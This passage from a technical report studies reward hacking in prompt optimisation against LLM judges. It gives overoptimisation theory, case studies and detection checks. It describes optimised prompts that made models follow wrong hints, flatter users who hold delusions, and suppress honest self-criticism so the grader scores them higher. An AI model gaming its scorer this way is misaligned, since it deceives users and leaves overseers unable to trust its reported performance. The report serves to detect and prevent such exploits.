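| Exploits an error of this judge | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | Gain shrinks |
| Exploits an error that both judges share | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain shrinks, unless people share the error |

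The same problem exists outside language models. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines studies that fit a model to past data and pick the decisions the model rates best. Of 55 such papers in the journal *Management Science*, 53 reported the model's forecast as the benefit. A common safeguard is sample splitting, where one model chooses the decisions and a second, fitted to separate data, evaluates them. This removes errors due to chance in the first sample, but not errors that both models make because they have the wrong form.

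In their simplest example, a treatment's strength runs from 0 to 1. Its true benefit rises steadily to 100 at a strength of 0.99, then drops to 0 at full strength. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, which fits well overall, with a root-mean-square error of 5.8. But the line is highest at full strength, so the analyst would choose full strength and expect a benefit of 99.5 where the true benefit is 0. Fitting a second line to fresh data would give the same line and the same forecast.

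Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, in a setting where no method could beat random assignment. The usual evaluation still showed employment gains of about 60%. The bias in their formula is the evaluating model's average error over the chosen decisions, which is the same as the signed gap. A judge that scores both the selection set and the test set has the same problem as the straight line. Using two reward models of the same design, trained on separate halves of the comparisons, might be no better.

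### How far a search can go before quality falls

Researchers usually measure how far a search has moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new system π and the starting one π₀:

d = E[ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ], with the output y drawn from π

The divergence is zero if the outputs are distributed as before, and it grows as the new system favours outputs that used to be unlikely. The simplest search to study is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.2 for 8 samples and 10 for 60,000.

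Gao and colleagues measured what happens to true reward as d grows. Since human labels are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which Gao and colleagues trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and checked the results with the large model. Writing r for √d, they found that the gain in true reward followed

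best-of-n: R = r(α − βr)

reinforcement learning: R = r(α − β log r)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later damage, and both depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at r = α/(2β) and returns to zero at four times the peak's divergence, while the reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times its peak's divergence. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

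They blame the fall mainly on outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher, and the search lengthens answers past the point where length helps. They also warn against using d to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain or loss. A prompt search need not follow either formula, since one rewrite can change the outputs a lot.

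The pattern doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true reward.

More labels let a search go further, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the true gain can't exceed

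σ √( 2 · min( d, log(1 + 2pm) ) )

where m is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, σ is the spread of true quality between outputs, and p is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given question. Once d passes the logarithm, further search can't raise this ceiling and may do harm. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true gain grew roughly as √(log m), though for the smallest proxies log m fitted about as well. If the gain were strictly proportional to √(log m), doubling it would take m⁴ comparisons.

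### When true reward rises, falls or does both

True reward doesn't always peak and then fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) consider how the true quality of the starting model's outputs changes as their proxy score rises. As n grows, best-of-n picks outputs with higher proxy scores.

Their theorem states that true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That is too strong, because they allow true quality to vary along the line in any way. Suppose quality is 0 for the lower half of the line, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 up to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Best-of-n then averages 0.49 for one sample, 0.90 for 10, 0.06 for 500 and almost 1 for 100,000, so it turns twice. A weaker statement does hold: true reward turns no more often than quality does along the line. If quality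 turns at most once, these are the possibilities:

| True quality as the proxy score rises | True reward as n grows |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Rises throughout |
| Rises, then falls | Rises and then falls, or falls from the start |
| Falls, then rises | Falls and then rises, or rises from the start |
| Falls throughout | Falls from the start |

The second row is the dangerous case, and a small region of error is enough to produce it. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong about only the top 5% of outputs. From about 50 samples onwards, a softer selection rule tuned on true scores earned about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n.

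### An example with five outputs

Wahi gives an example small enough to check by hand. A system has five possible outputs, and two scorers make different mistakes about them.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
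| 5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A overrates outputs 4 and 5, which are rare at the start. Scorer B scores every output almost correctly except output 1, which is the most common and the worst. The starting system's average true reward is 0.31.

With best-of-n and scorer A, output 5 wins whenever it is among the n samples, which has a probability of 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is 4% for 8 samples and over 99% for 1,000. The other probabilities follow in the same way and give these averages:

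| Samples | Score from A | True reward under A | Score from B | True reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | under 0.01 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | under 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | under 0.01 |

Scorer A is useful at first, because with 8 samples best-of-n mostly finds output 3, which is the best. With more samples, it finds the rare outputs that A overrates, and true reward falls towards 0.10 while the score keeps rising. Before the search, A's average score was within 0.01 of the true average, so a check of average scores on ordinary outputs would have found almost nothing wrong. Scorer B is never useful, because its error is on an output that the system already produces half the time.

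Wahi then replaces best-of-n with a more limited method, as a rough stand-in for a prompt. It has one parameter, t, and multiplies the five probabilities by e^(−t), 1, e^t, e^(1.5t) and e^(2t), then rescales them to add up to 1. Changing t can shift probability towards the later outputs or the earlier ones, but it can't single one out. The best-scoring values of t between −2 and 2 are as follows.

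| Scorer | Best-scoring t | Proxy reward | True reward | Divergence d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 1.22 |
| B | −2 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

Under scorer A, the limit on the dial prevents the collapse that occurs with best-of-n. With twice the range, the optimiser would choose t = 4 and true reward would fall to 0.40. Under scorer B, the limit doesn't help because a short move reaches the error. The system moves nearly three times as far under A as under B, yet it improves under A and is almost worthless under B. Real prompts don't work like a single dial, so the example can't show how often either case occurs.

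### What a limit on divergence guarantees

Divergence does put a ceiling on the harm. Let M be the width of the range of the scorer's errors, from its largest underestimate to its largest overestimate. Then

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M √(d/2)

The proof has two steps. The average of any quantity with range M differs between the old and new systems by at most M times their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs. Pinsker's inequality then shows that this distance is at most √(d/2).

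Scorer B's errors run from −0.05 to 0.90, so M is 0.95. With d at 0.44, the bound on the change in the gap is 0.44, and the actual change is 0.39. For scorer A, the bound is 0.78 and the actual change is 0.20. The bound is seldom tight enough to protect the small gains that a prompt search usually measures. When M is 1, it guarantees a change of less than 0.05 only if d is below 0.005. When d is above 2, the bound is useless because the gap can't change by more than M anyway.

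Limiting a prompt's length or the number of edits to it doesn't limit d. The instruction "Answer only in rhyming verse" has five words, but if it raises the share of answers that rhyme from one in a thousand to all of them, d is at least log 1,000, or 6.9. Three pages of advice that the model already follows might leave d close to zero. A cap on length makes the number of possible prompts finite, but doesn't limit how far each one can move the outputs. The guarantee requires measuring d on the outputs, which requires access to the model's output probabilities.

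### Whether prompts are safer to optimise than weights

The best argument for prompts is that people can read them. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) gave Qwen3-30B-A3B three tasks whose rewards had deliberate loopholes. One task rewarded a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question whenever a hint pointed to it. Another rewarded agreeing with a user's delusion, but only if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. The third required word puzzles with self-criticism, and the judge read the criticism, so a model could score higher by admitting no faults.

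GEPA optimised the model's prompt, and reinforcement learning separately optimised its weights. When the resulting systems exploited a loophole often, GEPA's prompts described the exploit more consistently than the retrained models' written reasoning did. Deleting the instructions that described the exploit reduced the exploitation and raised true reward. Retrained weights can't be edited this way. The models proposing prompt changes seemed unlikely to suggest exploits unprompted, so most GEPA runs included an explicit request for them.

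But readable prompts can still do harm. GEPA's prompts generally increased exploitation and lowered true reward until someone edited them. Biddulph and Carroll also chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, where reading its reasoning helps least. If the model already exploits a loophole unprompted, the optimised prompt need not describe it. Biddulph adds in a blog post about the same work, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, that phrases left after editing sometimes preserved part of the exploit.

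A second argument is that prompts can change a model's behaviour less than retraining can. In two of the three tasks, no prompt matched the reward that reinforcement learning achieved. If retraining can reproduce everything that prompts can do, its worst possible gap must be at least as large as theirs. But a search may not find those worst cases, and Wahi gives a counterexample to any ranking by distance alone.

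Suppose three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but a scorer gives the second one a full point. One method can move the probabilities only to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, and another only to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The first method moves them about twenty times as far (d is 0.280, compared with 0.013), but away from the error, so its gap falls from 0.33 to 0.15. The second method's gap rises to 0.40.

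Experiments don't support a general ranking either. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated systems of rules with known loopholes. Some came from real regulations that lawmakers later amended, some were synthetic, and the rest were versions of the synthetic ones set in fictional worlds. Each method was allowed the same number of attempts, and the table shows the percentage of known loopholes it found.

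| Method | Real regulations | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling many answers at once | 54 | 44 | 61 |
| Repeated prompting, with each loophole closed once found | 43 | 46 | 51 |
| EvoPrompt, which breeds new prompts from earlier ones | 53 | 52 | 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61 | 52 | 52 |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real regulations, tied with EvoPrompt on the synthetic rules, and did worse than both EvoPrompt and plain sampling on the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning scored 25 times as high as repeated prompting, but that figure comes from a single simulation of social media engagement.

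## Documented cases of prompts fitted to their scorer

### A judge's favourite vocabulary

People discover that a prompt has exploited its scorer only when they also measure the work in a second way. One of Wahi's contract-checking systems had to decide whether each clause broke a company rule, quote the offending words and explain the problem. A judge then compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The second measure was how precisely the system found defects.

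The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system found defects no more precisely than before.

Wahi reports that nothing in the earlier edits had indicated that the judge favoured certain words, but the failed cases may have. In Wahi's design, one model uses the judge's verdicts to diagnose the failed cases, and another edits the prompt to fix the fault. If a verdict lists a missing standard term as a fault in an explanation, adding the term is the obvious repair.

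The judge also rejected correct explanations for the same reason. In one case, the model and the human reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement, the model because the contractor couldn't control the target and the reviewer because the document was the wrong type of contract. The judge failed the model's explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. The starting figure of 23.1% was therefore probably too low, and the final 80.0% could be closer to the true quality. But if the explanations were as good before as after, the rise still doesn't reflect any improvement.

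The evidence for this case is thin. The sets in which a judge scored explanations had 9 to 19 cases each, but a set would need at least 65 cases to produce both 23.1% and 80.0%. The two rates probably come from different numbers of cases, such as 3 of 13 and 12 of 15. Chance is unlikely to explain a change that large, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Wahi also reports no human ratings of the new explanations, so the claim that they were no better rests on the unchanged precision in finding defects, which is a different skill from explaining them.

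### Essays revised for a judge

Experimenters had already seen scores stop tracking quality in loops that revise a text instead of a prompt. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, a language model graded each essay from 1 to 10 and gave advice, and the same model, acting as the author, rewrote it. Three people from a team of 23 graded each version by the same rubric, and nobody saw more than one version from the same series of rewrites.

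With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge shared blind spots because they were the same model, but the conversation they shared seems a likelier cause of the inflated scores. A judge that has just seen the author follow its advice may raise its score whether or not the essay improved. When a second copy of the judge graded each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had exploited the model's blind spots, this copy should have overrated them too. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when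 the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds.

A prompt optimiser normally has the judge grade each output in a separate call, which removes this cause of inflation. The experiment therefore supports keeping the calls separate more strongly than it supports expecting the same inflation in a prompt search.

### Legal exam answers and two judges

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tested whether a prompt tuned on one judge also scores well with another. They used LEXam, a collection of open questions from Swiss law exams. Both judges had the same grading instructions, but Qwen3-32B was more lenient than DeepSeek-V3, scoring answers written under the starting prompt 1 to 6 points higher out of 100.

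The optimiser was ProTeGi, which edits a prompt in response to written criticism. It used 60 questions to generate criticism and 240 others to choose prompts, and ran for six rounds. Each of the four task models also proposed its own prompts. ProTeGi normally learns from wrong answers, but these answers were scored rather than marked right or wrong, so Elganayni and colleagues had it learn from answers that scored lower than those written under the starting prompt.

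The table shows average scores on 2,541 test questions, with standard errors of about half a point.

| Task model | Strict judge: starting prompt | Strict judge: tuned on strict | Strict judge: tuned on lenient | Lenient judge: starting prompt | Lenient judge: tuned on strict | Lenient judge: tuned on lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.3 | 49.7 | 53.4 | 51.9 | 54.2 | 57.4 |
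| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 58.6 | 59.3 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.9 | 67.6 | 66.8 | 64.2 | 67.4 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 69.7 |

When the same judge guided the search and graded the test, scores rose by 2.8 to 6.7 points. Every prompt also scored higher with the other judge, by 1.0 to 12.1 points. Prompts tuned on the strict judge gained an average of 4.2 points with that judge and 3.1 with the lenient one, about three-quarters as much. Prompts tuned on the lenient judge gained 5.7 points with that judge and 6.7 with the strict one. A point may not be equivalent on the two judges' scales, but the gains clearly didn't depend on the quirks of just one judge.

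For three of the four task models, the prompt tuned on the lenient judge scored higher with the strict judge than the prompt tuned on the strict judge did. The lead was clear for gpt-oss-20b (3.8 points) and Qwen3-235B (6.1 points), but was 0.7 points for Qwen3-32B. For gpt-oss-120b, the prompt tuned on the strict judge led by 0.8 points. Either of these last two differences could be noise.

Elganayni and colleagues attribute the result to the kind of criticism each judge gave. The strict judge mostly objected to things an answer shouldn't have included, which led to prompts full of prohibitions and details from particular exam questions. The lenient judge mostly objected to omissions, which led to prompts with a general method, such as identifying the type of question before choosing a structure for the answer. The researchers recommend optimising with a lenient judge if the prompt has to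 do well with several judges.

The published prompts only partly fit this explanation. The prompt tuned on the strict judge for gpt-oss-120b is a general four-step method that also begins by identifying the type of question. The prompt tuned on the lenient judge for Qwen3-32B contains narrow reminders about notaries' duties and about combining copyright with data protection law. A general method may transfer well whichever judge's feedback produced it, and gpt-oss-120b is the only task model for which tuning on the strict judge worked at least as well as tuning on the lenient one.

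The two judges also differ in size, training and developer, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of leniency. A judge that is equally generous to every answer gives an optimiser the same comparisons as a strict one. Each cell in the table comes from a single optimisation run, and the standard errors don't include variation between runs. Comparing a strict and a lenient version of the same judge over several runs would be a better test of the advice.

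Elganayni and colleagues also tried a reward that took the lowest score from a group of judges, with Qwen3-32B as the task model. The resulting prompt gained 0.8 points with the group and 1.0 with the lenient judge, but lost 0.8 with the strict one. They blame conflicting criticism, since one judge's feedback was to add material and the other's was to remove it.

### Whether the legal answers improved

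No human ratings show whether the legal quality of the answers rose. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found the new ones more detailed and legally plausible. But they picked those answers for their score gains, so they can't represent the rest. All ten new answers were also longer than the old ones, and the judges didn't take off marks for length even when they mentioned it. If both judges overrate long answers, a score gain under one can carry over to the other without any improvement in the answers' legal quality.

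LEXam has questions in both English and German, and the starting prompt has the model reply in the language of the question. The prompt tuned on the lenient judge for gpt-oss-20b has the model write in German, with no exception for English questions. It gained 5.5 points with the lenient judge and 7.2 with the strict one, though a student who asked a question in English would probably see a German reply as a fault.

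The prompt tuned for Qwen3-235B using the strict judge contains a legal mistake. It uses "defamation under Art. 303 StGB" as an example, but Article 303 of the Swiss Criminal Code covers false accusation, and defamation comes under Articles 173 and 174. The prompt still raised scores by about 6 points with each judge. One wrong example may do little harm across 2,541 questions, but a lawyer reading the prompt would have caught the mistake, which the scores did not reveal.

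### Loopholes planted on purpose

Without a true reward, nobody can tell how much of the legal gain was exploitation. Biddulph and Carroll avoided this problem by planting the loopholes themselves. Each of their three tasks has a proxy reward with a known fault, and a second measure that corrects the fault and serves as the true reward.

- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice questions, half of which come with a hint towards a wrong answer. The hint might be a remark by the user or a fragment of grading code. The proxy reward gives credit for following the hint, and the true reward for the correct answer.
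- **Targeted Sycophancy** has users who ask about a delusional idea. For users who trust AI uncritically, the proxy reward measures how fully the response agrees with them. The true reward applies the same criteria to everyone, such as whether the response offers a realistic explanation and suggests talking to another person.
- **Word Chain** asks for a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a set phrase. In an example from *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, ROCK leads to ROLL and then to DICE, through "rock and roll" and "roll the dice".

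In Word Chain, the user also asks for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. The grader, GPT-5-mini, reads the whole response, including this self-criticism. A valid two-word chain scores 1.0, minus 0.1 for each extra word, and a single invalid link reduces the score to zero. A model can therefore score zero for honestly pointing out a weak link that the grader might have accepted without the criticism.

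The true reward for Word Chain averages two scores. The first is the same grader's score for the chain with all commentary removed. The second is 1 if the response contains at least one unhedged criticism of its own chain, and 0 otherwise. Biddulph and Carroll count every response without such a criticism as an exploit.

GEPA generally lowered true reward and raised the exploitation rate, which is the share of responses that used the loophole among those where it was available. The table shows the prompts with the highest proxy reward.

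| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU, best prompt for each of six kinds of hint | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.38 to 0.40 | 94% to 100% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

The Word Chain prompt ends by telling the model to call every connection valid "CONFIDENTLY" and never express doubt. Only 8% of the responses contained real self-criticism, and the two parts of the score averaged 0.24, so the chains alone must have scored about 0.40. The grader gave 0.63 when the commentary was included, so more than a third of the proxy reward came from the model's assurances about its own work.

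An exploit can also leave ordinary performance intact. In one version of Hinted MMLU, the hint was a black square beside a wrong option. With the best prompt, the model chose the marked option every time. Since those answers were all wrong, its true reward of 0.39 means it answered 78% of the questions without a hint correctly. Someone who checked only those questions would not notice the exploit.

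### How often the prompt states the exploit

When a response exploited a loophole, a judge checked whether the optimised prompt stated the exploit or, for a model retrained by reinforcement learning, whether the model's written reasoning did. Two people labelled a sample of the judges' decisions. They agreed with the judges on 88% of the labels and with each other on 93%.

The Word Chain comparison covers systems with high exploitation rates. When Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked the proposer for exploits, the prompt stated the exploit in 93% of cases. The figure was 32% without that request, and only 1% for the retrained models' reasoning. The 32% comes from a single run, because only one of nine runs without the request exploited the grader more than 60% of the time. The same was true of Targeted Sycophancy.

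The choice of judge matters more for the retrained models. Among those with the highest exploit rates in Targeted Sycophancy, GPT-5 found the exploit stated in the reasoning in 45% of cases. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that Claude Opus 5 would find it in about 75%. Across all three tasks, the two judges disagreed on 18% of the pieces of reasoning but only 4% of the prompts, because a prompt usually gives the exploit as a plain instruction. With either judge, prompts were clearly better than reasoning at revealing exploits.

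The rate of unprompted exploits was low in two of the tasks, but in Wahi's case the optimiser produced one without being prompted to. The kind of exploit probably explains the difference. A proposer may be less likely to write that a model should encourage the delusions of trusting users than to write that it should use the standard terminology, which looks proper. If so, the exploits that arise in ordinary use will tend to resemble good advice, and a reader will find them harder to spot than the ones in this experiment.

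### Editing the exploit out

After each run, Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro delete the passages that caused the exploit and keep the rest. The model received a description of the exploit in the main test, but in another test it received only a general definition of an exploit as any strategy that raises the score through a flaw in the grading. The table gives averages over the Word Chain runs. The last column follows from the other two, because the true reward is the average of the chain score and the share of responses with real self-criticism.

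| Word Chain prompts | True reward | Exploitation rate | Score of the chains alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| After GEPA | 0.39 | 47% | 0.25 |
| Edited with a description of the exploit | 0.49 | 25% | 0.23 |
| Edited with a general definition | 0.41 | 43% | 0.26 |

The description nearly halved the average exploitation rate, though the standard errors on that rate were up to 10 percentage points. The last column suggests that the rise in true reward came entirely from the return of self-criticism, since the chains themselves were about as good as before.

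On two of the three tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. On the third, the editor given only the general definition left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". It had no information that every user would ask for a critique, so the instruction looked like a harmless formatting rule. An editor, human or not, should therefore read the users' requests along with the prompt.

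One of the edited prompts still contains what looks like a second exploit. It recommends linking AIRCRAFT to COMPLETION through THE, using "the aircraft" and "the completion" as set phrases, and calls such pairs "acceptable and high-scoring". The user's message defines a set phrase as one whose meaning can't be fully derived from its words, so these pairs should fail. The editor had no instruction to remove this advice because the description covered only the missing self-criticism. The true reward doesn't reveal the problem either, because the same grader judges the chains.

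Deleting part of a prompt can also change when the remaining instructions apply. One Targeted Sycophancy prompt had separate instructions for trusting and sceptical users. The editor removed the instructions for trusting users, so the ones for sceptical users then applied to everybody. That was the right result here, but in another task the remaining instructions might not suit everyone.

### Limits of the planted loopholes

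Biddulph and Carroll tested only one task model and only simple exploits. They expect a model's reasoning to reveal exploits that require several steps, such as cheating on a programming test, about as well as a prompt would. Their table of best results shows how far exploitation can go, but not how often it happens, because all the prompts in it came from runs in which they had asked for exploits. In several of those runs, they also showed the proposer the responses of a retrained model that had already learned to exploit the reward.

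A few prompts caused exploits without describing them. One called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the model then copied the answer from the grading code more often. Another recommended words such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led the model to support users' delusions with false science. In an earlier version of Word Chain, some prompts banned weak connections but also required every chain to have exactly three words. The model usually met the length rule by using a weak connection and didn't mention that it was weak.

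Biddulph and Carroll think that a careful reader would notice such lines. They are easier to notice in a short prompt, but many optimised prompts contain instructions that have no effect. A program that tested which passages could be removed shortened the best Word Chain prompt from 1,787 characters to 663, and the proxy reward stayed about the same (0.63 before and 0.65 after). In all three tasks, prompts could be shortened by more than half and still state the exploit as clearly.

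### A suspicious prompt with a real gain

Odd text in a prompt doesn't prove that the prompt's gain is false. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA on an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. Language models judged whether each source was relevant and supported the claim, and a wrong answer reduced the whole reward to zero.

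The agent's two prompts grew from 1,069 words to 3,611 in total, and nearly half of the final text was a list of answers to training questions. The average reward still rose from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about topics the optimiser had never seen, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.051 to 0.107. The gain also held with a judge from another model family.

The memorised answers earned no extra reward, even on the training questions they belonged to, and a handwritten version of the prompt's general advice reproduced most of the gain. Lumer and colleagues had measured a much larger gain of 0.202 on their 24 selection tasks. They attribute the difference to luck in choosing a winner on so few tasks with a noisy judge. Reading the prompt could not have shown which parts helped or how much of the measured gain was real.

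### Signs of exploitation

These cases suggest signs to look for when comparing the outputs of a starting prompt with those of an optimised one, though each sign can also appear when the prompt has not been fitted to its scorer.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same phrases turn up in most outputs | Wahi's explanations, the word "Valid" in Word Chain | The users want a fixed format |
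| Outputs become longer as scores rise | The ten legal answers with the largest gains | The old answers left out necessary points |
| Outputs admit fewer doubts and weaknesses | Word Chain | The answers are right more often |
| One part of the score rises and related parts do not | Wahi's explanations | The edit was meant to improve only that part |
| The gain shrinks under another judge | Legal prompts tuned on the strict judge | The second judge is less sensitive |
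| The prompt describes the scoring instead of the work | Word Chain | The proposer's own instructions mention the score |

A program can find stock phrases by counting how many outputs contain each run of four or five words, before and after optimisation. A phrase that has gone from 2% of outputs to 80% should be tested by deleting it from a sample of outputs and having the judge grade them again. If the content is unchanged but the average grade falls, the difference estimates how many undeserved marks that judge was giving for the phrase. Removing the commentary in Word Chain tested a whole section of the response in the same way.

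Length is harder to test this way because cutting an answer usually removes content too. One option is to compare answers of similar length that the old and new prompts gave to the same question. If the new prompt has no advantage within those pairs, length probably accounts for much of the gain. A person still has to decide whether the extra text is useful.

Wrong answers best show whether optimisation has removed useful caveats. Suppose the starting prompt produces 30 wrong answers in 100 and expresses doubt in 20 of them, while the optimised prompt produces 29 wrong answers and expresses doubt in 4. The model is hardly more accurate, but the user now receives 25 confident errors instead of 10. A judge that rewards confidence will still score the optimised prompt higher.

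Regrading with a different judge can also miss an error if all the outputs being compared share it. Wu and colleagues had judges from other model families regrade saved outputs from two optimisers' prompts, and the better set kept its lead under every judge. But both optimisers had relied on a judge's grades or choices, so any flaw that optimisation had introduced into both sets of prompts would have cancelled out of the comparison. Including outputs from the starting prompt would have exposed such a flaw to any judge that didn't share the error.

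## Checks and limits to apply during a run

An optimiser can run for hours before anyone compares its outputs with the old ones. Checks fixed in advance can end a bad run early and stop the team from trusting whichever measure favours the new prompt after seeing all the results.

| When | Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Separate feedback, selection, monitoring and test items | Prompts that suit only the items used to choose them | Errors of the scorer |
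| Before | Written rules for stopping and accepting | A convenient measure chosen afterwards | A poor choice of measure |
| During | Mechanical checks on each new prompt | Broken prompts, changed formats, copied items | Bad advice in good form |
| During | Caps on edits and total length | A slow build-up of special cases | A short instruction with a large effect |
| During | A second scorer hidden from the optimiser | Errors peculiar to the first scorer | Errors that both share |
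| During | Blind comparison by people | Errors that the scorers share | Small differences, faults that raters can't see |
| After | Test items | Luck in the selection | Errors of whoever marks them |
| After | A reading of the prompt | Exploits stated in words | Exploits that resemble good advice |
| After | Removal of suspect passages, then rescoring | Passages that raise only the score | Exploits spread over the whole prompt |

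### Before the run

Besides the usual three sets, the team needs monitoring items for checks during the search. It can't use test items for these checks, because the results help decide when the search ends. The team also freezes the scorer and chooses an independent measure. For a value judgement, this will usually be people choosing blind between an old output and a new one. The written rule should state who chooses, what question they answer, how many pairs they see and what result is good enough to deploy.

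Before the real run, it is worth doing a short hostile run, which means telling the proposer to look for flaws in the grading, reading the result and repairing the scorer. The real run then starts from the original prompt. Biddulph and Carroll suggest optimising a prompt in this way to expose the loopholes in a reward, so that its builder can close them before training a model on it. In their word-chain task, a hostile run would have shown that the grader shouldn't see the model's commentary. A hostile run finds only the loopholes that the proposer tries, so a clean result doesn't prove that the scorer is safe.

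### Mechanical checks and their record

A program can check each new prompt before the task model runs on any item. Wahi's system applies each edit provisionally and confirms that the prompt still parses and still specifies the same output format. It also counts the edits and examples, and searches the new text for instructions to read files, browse or run commands. A language model then reviews the edit, but it can't overrule a rejection by the program. If the edit passes, the system runs the task again and restores the old prompt if the pass rate on the training cases has fallen.

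The reviewing model also looks for copying, such as a run of about ten words from a training case or a name that occurs in only one case. Simple string matching could do this more reliably. The string matching should also check for answers copied from the key, since many are shorter than ten words.

A rule can contain a specific number without being memorised. Wahi's test is whether the rule would still be right if someone replaced every case in the set. A maximum contract length passes if it was taken from company policy but fails if it was inferred from three failed cases, even if the wording is identical. The reviewer therefore has to know where the rule came from.

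Over about fifty rounds on ten sets of cases, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals.

| Event | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| New text told the model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed a canary item | 1 |

This record is less impressive than the total suggests. The last two events come from early versions of the system, and Wahi reports that a person found the placeholder after the program had promoted the prompt. Both rejections for too many examples occurred because the proposer's instructions allowed three examples per round, while the program allowed one. That leaves three rejections for forbidden instructions and six reversals.

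The reversals show the value of running the task again. The reviewing model had approved all six edits, including one that cut the pass rate on one set from 88.9% to 33.3%. But a rule that restores the old prompt when the score falls can't catch an exploit, because an exploit raises the score. No mechanical check would have caught the well-formed edit that filled explanations with terms that raised the judge's score, or the edit that deleted correct tax rules to match a faulty label.

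Wahi also lists judge errors that no mechanical check addresses. In one case, a contract clause contained both a forbidden 36-month term and a stray semicolon. The model correctly flagged the term, but the judge failed it for not flagging the semicolon. Wahi reports no comparison run without the checks, so their effect on the final prompts is unknown.

The evidence from held-out cases is also thin. On the largest set, an optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is a net gain of two cases, and repeating an unchanged run often moved a result by one case. If only those two marks changed, the standard error of the gain is about 7 points. The same kind of judge marked both groups, so the result is mild evidence against memorisation of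 the training cases but doesn't show whether the run exploited the judge.

These checks take little compute. On that run, diagnosing failures, drafting the edit and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, while running and marking the cases took about 45 million. A program that rejects a broken prompt before the cases are run saves nearly all the tokens a round would use.

### Caps on edits and length

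Wahi's program normally allows two edits and one added example per round. GEPA's proposer writes a complete new prompt, so a program would have to compare that prompt with its parent to count the changes.

A cap per round doesn't limit the total. One example per round becomes 20 after 20 rounds, and a single edit can replace a whole page, as Wahi points out. The team should also cap the prompt's total length and its total number of examples. These caps make the prompt easier to read and slow down memorisation, but as the rhyming-verse example showed, they don't limit how much the outputs change.

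### A second scorer that the optimiser never sees

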